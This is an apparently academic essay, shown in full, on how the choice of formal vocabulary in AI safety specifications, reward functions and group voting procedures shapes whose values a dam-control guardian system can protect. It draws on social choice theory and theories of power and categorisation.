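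The engineers could fix this by adding a variable that records where the morning's water went. Reward machines, small automata that record the relevant part of the past, are a more general solution. But standard reward machines output only fixed numbers, so they cannot represent noisy rewards, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025).

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function, and fewer could be expressed when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The counterexample is therefore not an isolated case, but random sets are not a sample of what people want, so the results can't be used to estimate how often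 a real stakeholder would run into the problem. Abel and colleagues also found a fast algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. Such a warning would help the villagers, because someone whose wish does not fit the format may otherwise get an approximation without knowing it.

Skalse and Abate identified kinds of tasks that a Markov reward function can almost never express. If a task has several objectives, the function can express only a weighted sum of them. It cannot express the rule that each plan should be judged by how the worst-off village fares. Suppose three plans give two villages safety scores of (4, 4), (10, 1) and (1, 10). The worst-off rule ranks the even plan highest, but under any positive weights at least one of the lopsided plans scores higher. Skalse and Abate compare their result to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that, under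 certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Designers who choose this format in effect take the utilitarian side in a dispute about distributive justice, perhaps unknowingly.

These results depend on a strict definition of expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. They show that if the reward only had to make one policy the best, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always does the same thing in the same state. They prefer the stricter test because an AI often fails to find the best policy, and then the ranking of the others matters. A guardian system's task falls between these two tests, since it has to separate acceptable plans from unacceptable ones. It is closest to Abel and colleagues' sets of acceptable policies, which reward functions also cannot always capture.

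A person may regard some outcome as so bad that nothing could compensate for any added chance of it. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) prove in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that no single number can represent this preference. If a drowning costs a million points and a unit of electricity earns one, the AI will accept a risk of just under one in a million for an extra unit, and a larger penalty only lowers the risk it will accept. They instead use two numbers and compare the second only when the first is tied. This does express the preference, but almost every plan for a real dam carries some risk of drowning, and two plans would rarely carry exactly the same risk. The AI would then give up any amount of electricity for the slightest gain in safety, which few villagers would want once they saw how much electricity they would lose.

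Other people refuse to rank a drowning against a lost wetland. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions about what a goal is, Markov rewards can represent someone's preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that any two options be comparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that treat some options as incomparable. A safety specification can leave the two losses unranked by setting one limit for drownings and another for the wetland, with no exchange rate between them. However, Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded evaluations from specifications, so the fishermen can demand at least thirty hectares of wetland but cannot specify that more is always better.

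No common format for stating objectives can express everything that the others can. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formats. Five of them, including LTL and reward machines, can each express something that the other four cannot. Subramani and colleagues also found that scoring whole runs and averaging the scores over possible outcomes cannot express the aim of bringing an event's probability to a threshold and being indifferent to any change beyond it. The dam's cap on drownings has this form, so a guardian system can express a kind of rule that even a very general reward function cannot.

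Abel and Ho (2026) suggest in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that researchers arguably chose the standard rules for adding up rewards because those rules make the calculation straightforward. That is a good engineering reason to adopt such a limited format, but it has nothing to do with whose values the format can express.

### Curves that count deaths

A format can also fix the unit of harm. The usual societal risk curve, for example, counts deaths. Each point on the curve limits how often accidents may kill at least a certain number of people. A curve for a valley could allow accidents that kill one or more people at most once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill ten or more at most once in 100,000 years.

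The curve distinguishes between plans that a simple count of deaths treats as equal. Suppose one plan kills one person every 1,000 years and another kills ten people at once every 10,000 years. Both average one death per 1,000 years, so a reward function that subtracts a fixed amount for each death scores them the same. The curve permits the first plan but rules out the second, whose accident is rarer but larger. A guardian system could easily apply the curve by treating it as a series of probability caps, one for each number of deaths.

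If an official asks the villagers to draw their curve, they can choose how high it starts and how steeply it falls, but they can't change the horizontal axis, which measures deaths. The curve looks the same whether the deaths are split evenly between the two villages or all occur in the lower one. It leaves out injuries and lost homes. Even a different unit might not capture a wetland drying out over ten years, since that is hardly an accident with a date. These limits don't make the format a bad choice for aviation, where deaths are easy to count and are what passengers mostly fear.

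Dalrymple and colleagues define the curve more loosely, as the yearly frequency of adverse events "of certain magnitudes", without specifying a unit. The researchers ARIA asked to adapt the curve could draw a separate one for hectares of wetland, or convert hectares into deaths and keep a single curve. If they converted, whoever set the conversion rate would decide the question the fishermen most wanted to discuss.

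### Could a rich enough language state everything?

A computer scientist might reply that only weak languages have these limits. In a general-purpose programming language, people can write any condition that a computer can check, and they can also define CTL and HyperLTL and use those. The villagers could program the rule about restoring the river, the comparison of risks and the test for leaks, as long as the model records the necessary information. If the designers choose such a language, its grammar excludes no condition that a machine could enforce.

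Some of the results above support this reply. Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward function can express a rule about what is possible in any one known environment, but that no single reward function can do so across all environments. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2021) explains that hyperproperties also reduce to ordinary rules if one modifies the system. The engineers can test for leaks by modeling two copies of the dam side by side, with different lists, and requiring that their releases always match.

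The objection is correct in principle, and it refutes the idea that formal languages are inherently unable to express certain values. But a guardian system protects only what someone has written down and the verifier can check.

One obstacle is the length of the specification. LTL cannot count without limit, so it cannot require that every dry spell in the wetland be followed by a wet spell of the same length. Over a plan of 720 hours, the villagers could list all 360 possible lengths. A language with a counter needs only a line or two, and *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) deals with agents that learn from rules of this kind. Other encodings are worse. Skalse and Abate point out that expressing the rule about the starting state as a reward would require someone to list by hand every state from which the agent can return.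 One of the most expressive formats that Subramani and colleagues studied may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. For a model with 1,000 states and ten actions, that is ten million functions.

ARIA seems to have seen this problem, since it wrote in its April 2024 call that it is "more concerned with description length than computational complexity". A defender of universal languages can also cite the standard theorem that moving from one such language to another lengthens the shortest statement of any rule by at most a fixed amount, because someone can write a translator once and reuse it. If a programmer adds a definition of "equal risk" to a shared library, every village can use it in one line. This is a good answer, and AI systems that write code make it stronger. However, the villagers then depend on whoever wrote the definition. They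 also have to check that it matches what they meant by "equal risk", and a long formula is hard to check even if an AI wrote it quickly.

Undecidability is a more famous obstacle, but it matters less to a guardian system than one might expect. In a universal language, no algorithm can determine for every rule and every plan whether the plan complies. Designers often restrict their languages for this reason. For example, *Do It for HER* (2026) extends a temporal logic with theories such as arithmetic on real numbers, then picks out a fragment that adds no decidability problems beyond those of the theories themselves. A guardian system's verifier, however, needs only a proof about the plan in front of it, and the AI that draws up the plans can look for ones that are easy to prove safe. Within a finite model and a fixed thirty days, a computer could also check any plan against any rule by brute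 force, given enough time.

The main difficulty is computation time. For a dam model with 1,000 states, a rule that compares two runs needs a system with a million states, and one that compares three needs a billion. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formats in their comparison is tractable in general, though they leave the trade-off between expressiveness and tractability for future work. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) similarly describes a format that allows arbitrary functions of the past as very powerful, but says it over-complicates the calculation and needs input from the user. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) attributes much of LTL's success to a compromise between expressiveness and decidability.

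If a rule were too hard to check, the guardian system could not show that any plan obeys it, so the backup controller would run the dam day after day. The company would soon ask the villagers to withdraw the rule or replace it with a simpler one. They could refuse, but they would then be holding up everyone's electricity over a rule that most of the blocked plans might already obey.

Finally, a computer needs data to evaluate each term in a rule. A universal language lets the fishermen write "the wetland is healthy" as a predicate, but the computer must still work out from measurements whether it is true. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that neural networks could learn concepts that are hard to define by hand, so the engineers might train one on photographs of healthy and dying wetlands. But the network would give identical photographs the same verdict, a limit that *Rewarding DINO* (2026)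 acknowledges for a model that computes rewards from images. Water that has lost its oxygen can look much like water that has not, so the network could miss the difference. The engineers could add an oxygen sensor, but the network would still learn what "healthy" means from the people who labelled the photographs, who may never have fished there.

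## How the choice of vocabulary changes a group's decision

Even if the designers meet every demand so far and the villagers can express any rule they like, the choice of vocabulary can still change what the villagers decide as a group, because someone has to choose the propositions they vote on.

### Three villagers and three forms

The engineers want to know when people would say a plan protects a village, so they ask Ada, Ben and Carla to judge an example. Let *p* be "the plan protects the upper village", *q* be "the plan protects the lower village" and *s* be "the plan treats the two villages alike", which is true if the plan protects both villages or neither.

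| | *p* | *q* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the form lists *p* and *q*, the majority finds that the plan protects both villages, which is Ada's view. If it lists *p* and *s*, the majority finds that the plan protects the upper village and treats the two differently, so it does not protect the lower one, which is Ben's view. If it lists *q* and *s*, the result is Carla's view. Whoever drafts the form can therefore choose whose view the group adopts without anyone changing their mind.

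None of the forms leaves anything out. A villager who answers *p* and *s* has also answered *q*, because the plan protects the lower village exactly when *p* and *s* are both true or both false.

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine people's judgments on linked propositions. In *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008) give a similar example based on the German parliament's 1991 debate about leaving Bonn for Berlin. The debate included motions to move the parliament, to move the government, and to keep the two in the same city. Decisions on any two settle the third, and Cariani and colleagues see no reason to treat any of them as less basic than the others.

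### Rules that work the same way in any vocabulary

A voting rule is translation invariant if it gives the same result in every vocabulary that can draw the same distinctions:

$$\tau(A(v_1,\dots,v_n))=A(\tau(v_1),\dots,\tau(v_n))$$

Here each subscripted *v* is one voter's complete view, *A* is the voting rule, and τ translates views from one vocabulary into another. Voting and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the views and then voting.

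Majority voting on each proposition fails this test. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the three views in terms of *p* and *q* are 11, 10 and 01, and the majority result is 11. In terms of *p* and *s*, the same views are 11, 10 and 00, and the majority result is 10. But 11 in the first vocabulary translates as 11 in the second, not 10.

The result changes because the vocabulary determines which view looks like a compromise. In terms of *p* and *q*, Ada disagrees with each of the others on one proposition, while Ben and Carla disagree on two. In terms of *p* and *s*, Ben is in the middle. Cariani and colleagues prove that a measure of distance between views stays the same when the views are translated into another vocabulary only if it treats all differing views as equally far apart. So a rule that gives credit for near-agreement has to depend on the vocabulary.

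They also prove that, given enough propositions, a translation-invariant rule must group voters who have identical views and adopt the view of one group. Plurality voting on complete views does this by adopting the view with the most supporters.

Ada, Ben and Carla all hold different views, and a translation-invariant rule cannot choose among these views by their content. It has to favor one of the voters, perhaps whoever comes first on the list. This violates anonymity, the requirement that it should not matter who casts which vote. A translation-invariant rule is also open to strategic voting unless it is a dictatorship. If Ada's view wins ties, the group will conclude that the plan treats the villages alike. Carla can prevent this by pretending to share Ben's view, which then wins by two votes to one.

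For *n* voters, these results hold only with at least log₂(*n* + 2) propositions, so three villagers need three propositions and 1,000 villagers need ten. With only two propositions, three villagers can instead adopt any view that two of them share or, if all three disagree, the one view that nobody holds. This rule is anonymous and translation invariant, but it would lead the villagers to conclude that the plan protects neither village, even though all three believe it protects at least one.

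Cariani and colleagues suggest letting the group leave questions open. If it reports every view that ties for first place, it can treat all voters equally in any vocabulary. Ada, Ben and Carla would then conclude only that the plan protects at least one village, but for a guardian system, leaving a question open has the same effect as answering no.

Even a translation-invariant rule can give a different result when the vocabulary becomes richer. Suppose four of seven villagers think a plan protects both villages, and three think it protects only the upper one. Under plurality voting, the four win. Then the engineers add a question about the wetland. The four split evenly on it and the three agree, so the three are now the largest group, and the villagers' collective answer becomes that the plan does not protect the lower village. Near-copies of an option can split its support in a similar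 way, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this weakness among those that AI training inherits when it combines people's preferences.

### Changing the questions on purpose

A chair who understands these effects can exploit them. In *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, Dietrich (2013) imagines a central bank whose chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, although two of its three members disagree. The chair replaces that question with two others: whether the economy will grow, and whether growth would raise prices. A majority answers yes to each, and together the two answers imply that prices will rise.

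Dietrich shows that if the chair must never be able to reverse a verdict on a proposition by changing the other questions, the group has to decide each proposition solely by the votes on it. But the bank's chair reversed a verdict that only followed from the votes. Dietrich shows that the group could protect those verdicts too, on any agenda with more than one question, only with a dictator or a rule that gives the same answer whatever people think.

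A group can get weaker protection by always adopting one member's complete view, though not always the same member's. The chair then cannot reverse any verdict that all members share. Plurality voting on complete views works this way. However, if the group also wants each proposition decided only by the votes on it, then for most agendas it must again accept a dictator.

The main exception is an agenda on which each proposition implies the next, as "the limit should be at most one in a million" implies "the limit should be at most two in a million". Majority votes on these propositions give the median villager's limit, and a chair who adds or removes some of them cannot reverse the verdict on the rest. The villagers' vote on a single risk threshold is therefore unusually well protected, though this protection does not cover the choice of what the threshold measures.

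Dietrich studies only whether a chair can manipulate the result, not how often real chairs do. His model allows for limits on which agendas a chair may set. The order of votes can also change the result, even if preferences stay the same, but Barberà and Gerber (2017) note that the power to set that order is not absolute.

### Averages and linked numbers

When a group is choosing a number, its vocabulary includes a scale. Suppose three villagers propose limits of 1, 10 and 100 drownings in a million. The average is 37 on an ordinary scale but 10 on a logarithmic one, which risk analysts often use. Dietrich and List (2026) explain in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that an average means little if the choice of scale is arbitrary. The median is 10 on both scales. Using the median also gives villagers no reason to exaggerate, whereas someone who wants a lower average can propose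 an absurdly strict limit.

Medians can be inconsistent with each other when variables are linked. Dietrich and List describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The panel's figure for GDP therefore depends on whether its members vote on GDP or on the two factors.

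This is the same problem as the three forms, but with numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more variables are linked in this way, no rule can at once accept all consistent opinions, treat voters equally, stay neutral between competing views, always return a consistent result and rule out strategic voting.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) avoid strategic voting by adding the assumption that everyone's preferences are weighted sums over the same fixed list of features. They show that if people then vote separately on each choice the AI may face, nobody gains by lying. The method works equally well with a longer list, which can represent more complicated preferences. But it takes the list as given, so it doesn't protect people from a badly chosen one.

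### Bargaining over a larger set of options

The villages may also agree on all the facts but want different things. For irreconcilable differences of this kind, ARIA's October 2024 call proposed research on "quantitative bargaining solutions", which start from what each side would gain from an agreement compared with having none. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

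Suppose the upper village's favourite agreement is worth (1, 0), meaning one unit to the upper village and nothing to the lower, and the lower village's favourite is worth (0, 1). The villages can also alternate between the two agreements to reach any pair of gains that adds up to one. Both solutions then give (0.5, 0.5).

Now suppose a richer language can also express an agreement worth (2, 0), perhaps one in which the releases depend on the weather forecast. If the upper village gains *x*, the lower village can gain at most 1 − *x*/2. The Nash solution maximises

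$$x\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right),$$

which gives *x* = 1. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the upper village could have gained two units and the lower village one, so each gets half of that. Both solutions now give (1, 0.5).

The upper village's gain has doubled and the lower village has lost nothing. But in other cases the lower village would lose. Suppose the old language could also express a compromise worth (0.8, 0.8), which would be the outcome under both solutions. Once the language can express the (2, 0) agreement, the Nash solution moves to about (1, 0.67) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about (1.14, 0.57). The lower village is worse off under both because the language can now express an agreement that the village would never have accepted.

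Unlike averages, these solutions give the same agreement whatever units each village uses to measure its own gains. But they still depend on which agreements the language can express, and the villages' negotiators may not know which ones it leaves out.

### What each rule ignores

More generally, the economist Amartya Sen observes in *The Informational Basis of Social Choice* (2011) that any procedure for social choice uses some kinds of information and ignores others. Majority voting, for example, takes no direct account of how strongly people feel or how poor they are. In *Poverty analysis should go beyond income level*, an extract from his 1998 Nobel lecture, Sen discusses the traditional measure of poverty, which counts the people whose income is below a certain line. This measure falls if someone takes money from the poorest person and uses it to lift another person just over the line.

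One can describe a rule's informational basis by listing the differences that cannot affect its verdict. The dam's specification, for example, gives the same verdict whether or not the wetland dries out. When people vote on the specification, the voting rule excludes further information.

On a second committee, two members think the plan protects both villages and one thinks it protects neither. Like Ada, Ben and Carla, they vote two to one for *p* and two to one for *q*, so a form with these propositions gives both committees the same result. But everyone on the second committee thinks the plan treats the villages alike, while Ben and Carla think it does not. The totals for *p* and *q* do not show this difference. Plurality voting on complete views takes it into account, but ignores how similar the views are.

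The vocabulary can also obscure what kind of question people are answering. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that a formal agenda does not record whether a proposition expresses a preference or a judgment of fact. One might want to count everyone equally on preferences but give experts more weight on facts. "The plan protects the upper village" depends on both a fact, how high the water will rise, and a preference, how much risk people will accept. If the designers make it a single basic term, a rule that gives the engineers extra weight on the water level also gives them extra weight on the acceptable risk.

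Every rule ignores something, so that alone is not an objection to any of them. Most people are glad, for example, that elections ignore wealth. But the villagers can't judge whether a rule ignores the right things unless someone tells them what it ignores.

### When people can talk and object

The formal results mostly hold people's opinions fixed and let someone else choose the questions. In a meeting, though, Carla could complain that the form doesn't mention equal treatment. If the villagers then voted on all three propositions, they would find that they had contradicted themselves and would have to talk it through. This makes a biased form much easier to correct than a missing variable, because the engineers don't need to change the model.

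The results also depend on how people disagree. If more than half the villagers hold the same complete view, majority voting returns that view in every vocabulary. But ten yes-or-no propositions allow 1,024 complete views, so in a long specification no single view is likely to have a majority unless people vote in blocs.

The villagers also can't try every vocabulary. If we ignore the order of the propositions and count a proposition and its negation as the same, there are three vocabularies for two propositions, 840 for three and more than 54 billion for four. Most are too contrived for anyone to propose, but enough remain that an honest designer could still influence the result by accident.

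Sometimes there are good reasons to prefer one vocabulary. An engineer might argue for *p* and *q* because each depends on separate evidence, such as the height of that village's flood walls. Carla might reply that she cares most about equal treatment, and that it should not be a by-product of two other votes. Cariani and colleagues recommend translation invariance for groups that cannot settle this debate or have no chance to hold it, and they doubt that every such debate has an answer.

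On questions of fact, larger groups may help. Dietrich and List prove that medians approach the truth as a group grows, if its members judge independently, are equally reliable, and each guess too high less than half the time and too low less than half the time. Contradictions then become rarer, because the true answers are consistent with each other. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, and the theorem does not apply if the villagers disagree about what they want.

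People's views about the right procedure can also shift with the wording. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (Bonnefon, 2009), 260 people read seven experts' opinions of an employee. Four experts considered him competent and four considered him motivated, but only two thought he was both. Asked whether he was "competent and motivated", 61 per cent of participants followed the majority on each trait and said yes. When the words were "incompetent and unmotivated", with the same pattern of opinions, 45 per cent did. In a second experiment, which used "or" instead of "and", the wording again changed which procedure most participants followed.

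The participants answered alone and always saw the positive wording first, so the experiments cannot show whether discussion would have removed the effect. Bonnefon also cites research in which juries that settled the facts before discussing a verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied with their deliberations. This somewhat supports asking the villagers about each village separately, even though Ada's view would then win.

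## What kind of power the choice of categories gives

An engineer who leaves the wetland out of a model, or drafts the form on which the villagers vote, changes what happens in the valley without outvoting anyone. Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about whether this counts as power. Each of their main concepts of power has its own test, and the designers meet some of these tests more easily than others.

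### A lost vote, a missing question and a forgotten loss

According to the simplest concept of power, whoever prevails in an open disagreement about a decision has power. The sociologist Steven Lukes, whose *Power: A Radical View* (1974) set out three concepts of power, called this one the one-dimensional view. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes him as saying that it applies where "there is an observable conflict of (subjective) interests". Robert Dahl had applied a test of this kind to New Haven. He checked whether a supposed ruling elite regularly got its way on important issues, and found that different groups won on different issues.

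Suppose the valley holds ten votes on risk limits, and the lower village wins six of them and the dam company wins four. The engineers who built the model have no vote, so by Dahl's test they have no power. The fishermen, who voted for a stricter limit on drownings and lost, would know who had outvoted them.

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this test covers only the questions that people get to decide. A year later, in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, they used the term "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. At the meeting about the dam, a fisherman might ask for a rule about the wetland, and the official in charge might reply that the form has no field for it and move on. There is no vote for anyone to lose, but a researcher could still detect this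 power by collecting complaints and tracing where each one stopped.

The designers' control goes further than a chair's usual control of an agenda. In Dietrich's example, the bank's board could have answered the question that its chair removed, and a member could have asked to put it back. But even if the fishermen persuaded the meeting to discuss the wetland and vote unanimously to protect it, there would still be no rule that the guardian system could check.

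Looking for blocked complaints works only if people complain, so Lukes added a third concept to cover cases where they don't. *Social theory and the problem of power* (Social Theory Applied, 2013) quotes his suggestion that the "supreme exercise of power" may be to shape what other people want, so that they comply without a struggle. Fifteen years on, the valley's wetland could be gone without anyone mentioning it. Villagers would report problems through an app that has boxes for floods and power cuts, and schoolchildren would learn about the river from the model's four numbers.

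Their silence has other possible explanations, though. The fishermen may have found better jobs. They may have limited their wishes to what seemed possible, a process the social theorist Jon Elster studied as adaptive preferences. Or they may complain at home but have given up on meetings. James Scott argued that slaves and serfs similarly hid their dissent from their masters. To show that the vocabulary has shaped their desires, a researcher would need some idea of what they would have wanted without it. It would help to compare them with people in a similar valley whose app has a box for the wetland. Without such evidence, a critic can too easily attribute his own wishes to the villagers.

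### The power to name

In *The Social Space and the Genesis of Groups*, Bourdieu (1985) argues that people fight over the categories through which they see society. He places acts of naming on a range from the insult to the official title. Anyone can insult a neighbour, who can answer back, but an official who confers a title acts with the state's authority, so other people have to take the title into account whether or not they agree with it.

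His examples are about work. France's national statistics office produces a classification of occupations that has nearly the force of law, and a job title can bring rights that don't depend on what its holder does. Two people may do the same work for different pay because only one has a permanent post. A primary school teacher can resist a little by calling himself an *enseignant*, a word that also covers secondary school and university teachers.

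If a fisherman calls the dam company a wetland killer, the company can dismiss him as a crank. The engineers' thirty-hectare definition of "wet" is also one opinion among several until the regulator gives them power by adopting it. A wetland with twenty-nine hectares under water is then officially dry, however many fish live in it.

Bourdieu also thinks that naming helps to create groups, because people with a vague shared unease can start to act together once someone states publicly what they have in common. A model that listed "wetland users" beside the two villages would give the fishermen a reason to organise and a claim to a seat at the meeting. But the fishermen are badly placed to demand this change. According to Bourdieu, the people most visible under the existing categories are best placed to change them, but generally least inclined to. Excluded groups often rely on sympathetic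 professionals whose interests only partly match theirs, so the fishermen may need help from a hydrologist who cares more about publishing on wetlands than about fishing.

### Having no word for it and having no box for it

So far the fishermen have known what they were losing, but the philosopher Miranda Fricker writes about people who may not. She uses "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where a gap in a society's shared concepts puts someone at an unfair disadvantage in understanding an experience or explaining it to others. The disadvantage is unfair when the gap exists because that person's group had less than a fair chance to contribute to those concepts.

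Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, contrasts two cases. Carmita Wood, an American university employee, suffered unwanted sexual advances at work before anyone had a name for this. She was upset and intimidated, but could not make full sense of it until she and other women talked it through and arrived at the term "sexual harassment". Joe, the hero of Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, understands that a religious fanatic is stalking him, but the police don't, and their form has no box for it. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, calls the first harm cognitive and the second communicative. He counts both as hermeneutical injustice because in each case an important experience is unintelligible to someone at a crucial moment.

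This difference matters a good deal to anyone consulting the villagers. Suppose that families from both villages used to meet at the wetland every August to fish, lend each other nets and settle quarrels. After it dries out, quarrels last longer and people feel that the valley has become less friendly, but nobody connects this with the water. If an engineer asked them which variables the model lacked, they would have nothing to suggest. They would first need time to talk among themselves, as Wood did. The fishermen, by contrast, may have a dozen words for the state of the water and be able to say exactly what has gone wrong, so they need someone to add a variable to the model.

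Fricker's term may not strictly apply to the fishermen. If the engineers understand them and only the software cannot represent what they say, no person has failed to understand them. The term fits better if the regulator gets so used to the model's vocabulary that it can no longer understand a complaint that falls outside it.

### The dispute over The Coordinator

In the 1990s, computer scientists and social scientists argued about imposed categories in office software. Terry Winograd, Fernando Flores and colleagues had designed The Coordinator, a message system that drew on speech act theory, the philosophical study of how people do things by speaking, such as making a promise. Users chose each message's type, such as a request or a promise, from a small set, wrote the text, and entered how the message related in time to earlier and expected ones. The software tracked these commitments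 and warned of possible breakdowns. Flores and colleagues wrote that they were teaching people "an ontology of linguistic action".

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought that the theory brought "an agenda of discipline and control over organization members' actions". In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), she argued first that the labels misdescribe conversation. What a remark counts as often depends on how the listener responds, so a speaker can't always classify it in advance. The Coordinator still required the speaker to do so.

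Suchman's second argument came from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied young Americans and their cars. Adults called them teenagers, but they called themselves hotrodders and decided among themselves who deserved the name and how a hotrodder should behave. Suchman concluded that a category scheme imposed from outside can be a means of control, and that people can resist it by refusing to use it or by inventing their own.

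She also quoted the designers' remark that the software had done best where users were "relatively confident about their own position and the power they have". She took this to mean that it reproduced an established order. That doesn't follow, since a tool may work well in a settled hierarchy without helping to keep it in place. She also cited reports that some users ignored parts of the system, which suggests that they could escape its discipline fairly easily.

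Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that he had never meant the categories as a full account of human talk. Computer programs need explicit categories, and he wanted to know which ones would help people act. He compared The Coordinator to bookkeeping. When his grandfather started a small business, he paid for purchases out of his pocket and put customers' money back into it. As the business grew, he needed systematic records, partly for the tax authorities. A company with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers could not function if every office invented its own accounts. Winograd thought large organisations needed standard structures, so the question for him was how to impose them appropriately.

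He conceded that explicit labels suit some work better than others, and that they had been far more successful in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He also conceded that designers can represent a situation successfully only if the people who live in it take part, and that it is dangerous to believe any representation captures everything that matters to people.

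Suchman (1995) answered in *Speech Acts and Voices* that she did not oppose categories as such. She wrote that the politics lies in "who gets to define relevant categories, and who or what gets categorized". She objected to designers who assume they know which categories are good for an organisation's members better than the members do. She thought The Coordinator reflected a manager's view of what goes wrong in offices. That view need not be oppressive, but presenting it as universal hides everyone else's. She also rejected effectiveness as a neutral test, because someone first has to decide what the software should be effective at.

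By this point Winograd and Suchman disagreed less than their tone suggested. Winograd had agreed that users should take part, and Suchman had agreed that general categories can be useful. But the participation Winograd described was limited. His colleagues' company sold a graphical tool that let employees help describe their own workflows, while the underlying theory of requests and promises stayed the same. In terms of the three layers, employees could contribute to the domain vocabulary but had no say over the general language. Neither Winograd nor Suchman presented a systematic study of the software in use. Suchman relied mainly on the designers' writings, as her critics pointed out, and Winograd on his experience with customers.

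Winograd's argument from bookkeeping is even stronger for a guardian system, because a verifier cannot check a rule whose terms are vague. But an office worker who disliked The Coordinator's labels could choose one carelessly and explain herself in the text, whereas the verifier will not take into account a villager's note about the wetland, however eloquent it is.

### When nobody remembers choosing

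Suchman could name the people who had designed The Coordinator and argue with them, but that gets harder as categories age. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Bowker and Star examine systems such as the International Classification of Diseases and racial classification under apartheid. They observe that classifications are everywhere in people's lives yet "ordinarily invisible". They write that every category favours some point of view and silences another, which they regard as inescapable and call "not bad, but dangerous".

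At the dam, the four numbers might first appear only in the guardian system. Then the insurers use them to set premiums, the regulator asks for them in annual reports, and a second dam copies the model to save money. By then, adding a variable would mean changing contracts, forms and software in several organisations. A young engineer who wonders why the model has no wetland will hear that this is how people model dams. The original engineers may have retired, so nobody is deliberately exercising power over the wetland, but the fishermen are worse off than at the start.

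People can make such choices visible again. In its summary of Bowker and Star's book, the Social Science Research Council compares their work in the archives of classification design to an urban historian's reading of highway permits and zoning decisions. Such work is possible only if someone kept a record of what the designers considered and left out.

### Defining a word to suit oneself

The engineers at the dam left out the wetland by mistake, but some people choose definitions because they stand to gain from them. In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields criticises philosophers for assuming that people who argue over a concept are all trying to find the best account of it. He defines conceptual domination as using institutions or institutional authority to get a view of a concept widely accepted and enforced, because the view serves interests that are unrelated to inquiry or obstruct it.

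One of his cases is a 2017 bill in the US Congress to ban pyramid schemes. Lobbyists for multi-level marketing companies helped to draft it. These companies sell through unsalaried distributors, who also earn money by recruiting more distributors. Courts had asked whether anyone outside the network bought the products, because if nobody did, the money had to come from new recruits. The bill banned schemes that paid people mainly for recruiting instead of for sales to "ultimate users", but it defined an ultimate user as anyone who used the product, including distributors. A company could therefore pass the test even if its distributors were its only customers.

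A dam company could do the same with "wetland". Suppose it sells the water it withholds from the fish, and gets the regulator to define a wetland as any ground with standing water, without hearing the ecologists who disagree. That would be conceptual domination. The engineers' honest mistake did the wetland just as much harm, but it was not conceptual domination.

The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Shields looks for conspicuously bad reasoning, the use of authority to cut off discussion and a refusal to engage with peers, but treats none of these as proof. Sincerity doesn't resolve the question either, because people can be wrong about their own motives. An honest engineer might also copy the company's definition from the regulations without knowing where it came from. Shields advises people who want to improve a concept to check first whether someone with formal authority has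 been imposing it.

Leaving non-experts out of a discussion is not always domination. Shields doesn't object to cell biologists defining cell death without asking the public. He objects to excluding peers, and who counts as a peer depends on the question. In the valley, hydrologists know best how the water moves and fishermen know best when the fishing is good, but everyone is a peer on whether the wetland is worth protecting.

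### Power without a motive

Conceptual domination requires a certain kind of motive. Power in general does not, but it requires more than causing an effect. A heron that nests on a sensor and ruins a month of readings may affect which plans pass, and so may a typist who drops a line from a file. Neither has power over the villagers, because neither can choose the outcome and make it last. The engineers can do both, and they have power over an interest of the villagers if they can decide whether the guardian system can protect it and if the villagers cannot reverse that decision without them.

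This definition does not require intention. Bachrach and Baratz's word "manipulating" seems to require it, and *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises them for failing to separate covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. Suchman mentions Langdon Winner's example of the bridges over Long Island's parkways, which were high enough for cars but too low for city buses. The bridges kept out people who depended on public transport, and on Winner's argument this was political whatever the builders intended. Similarly, the fishermen depend on the engineers' choice even if the engineers never thought about fish.

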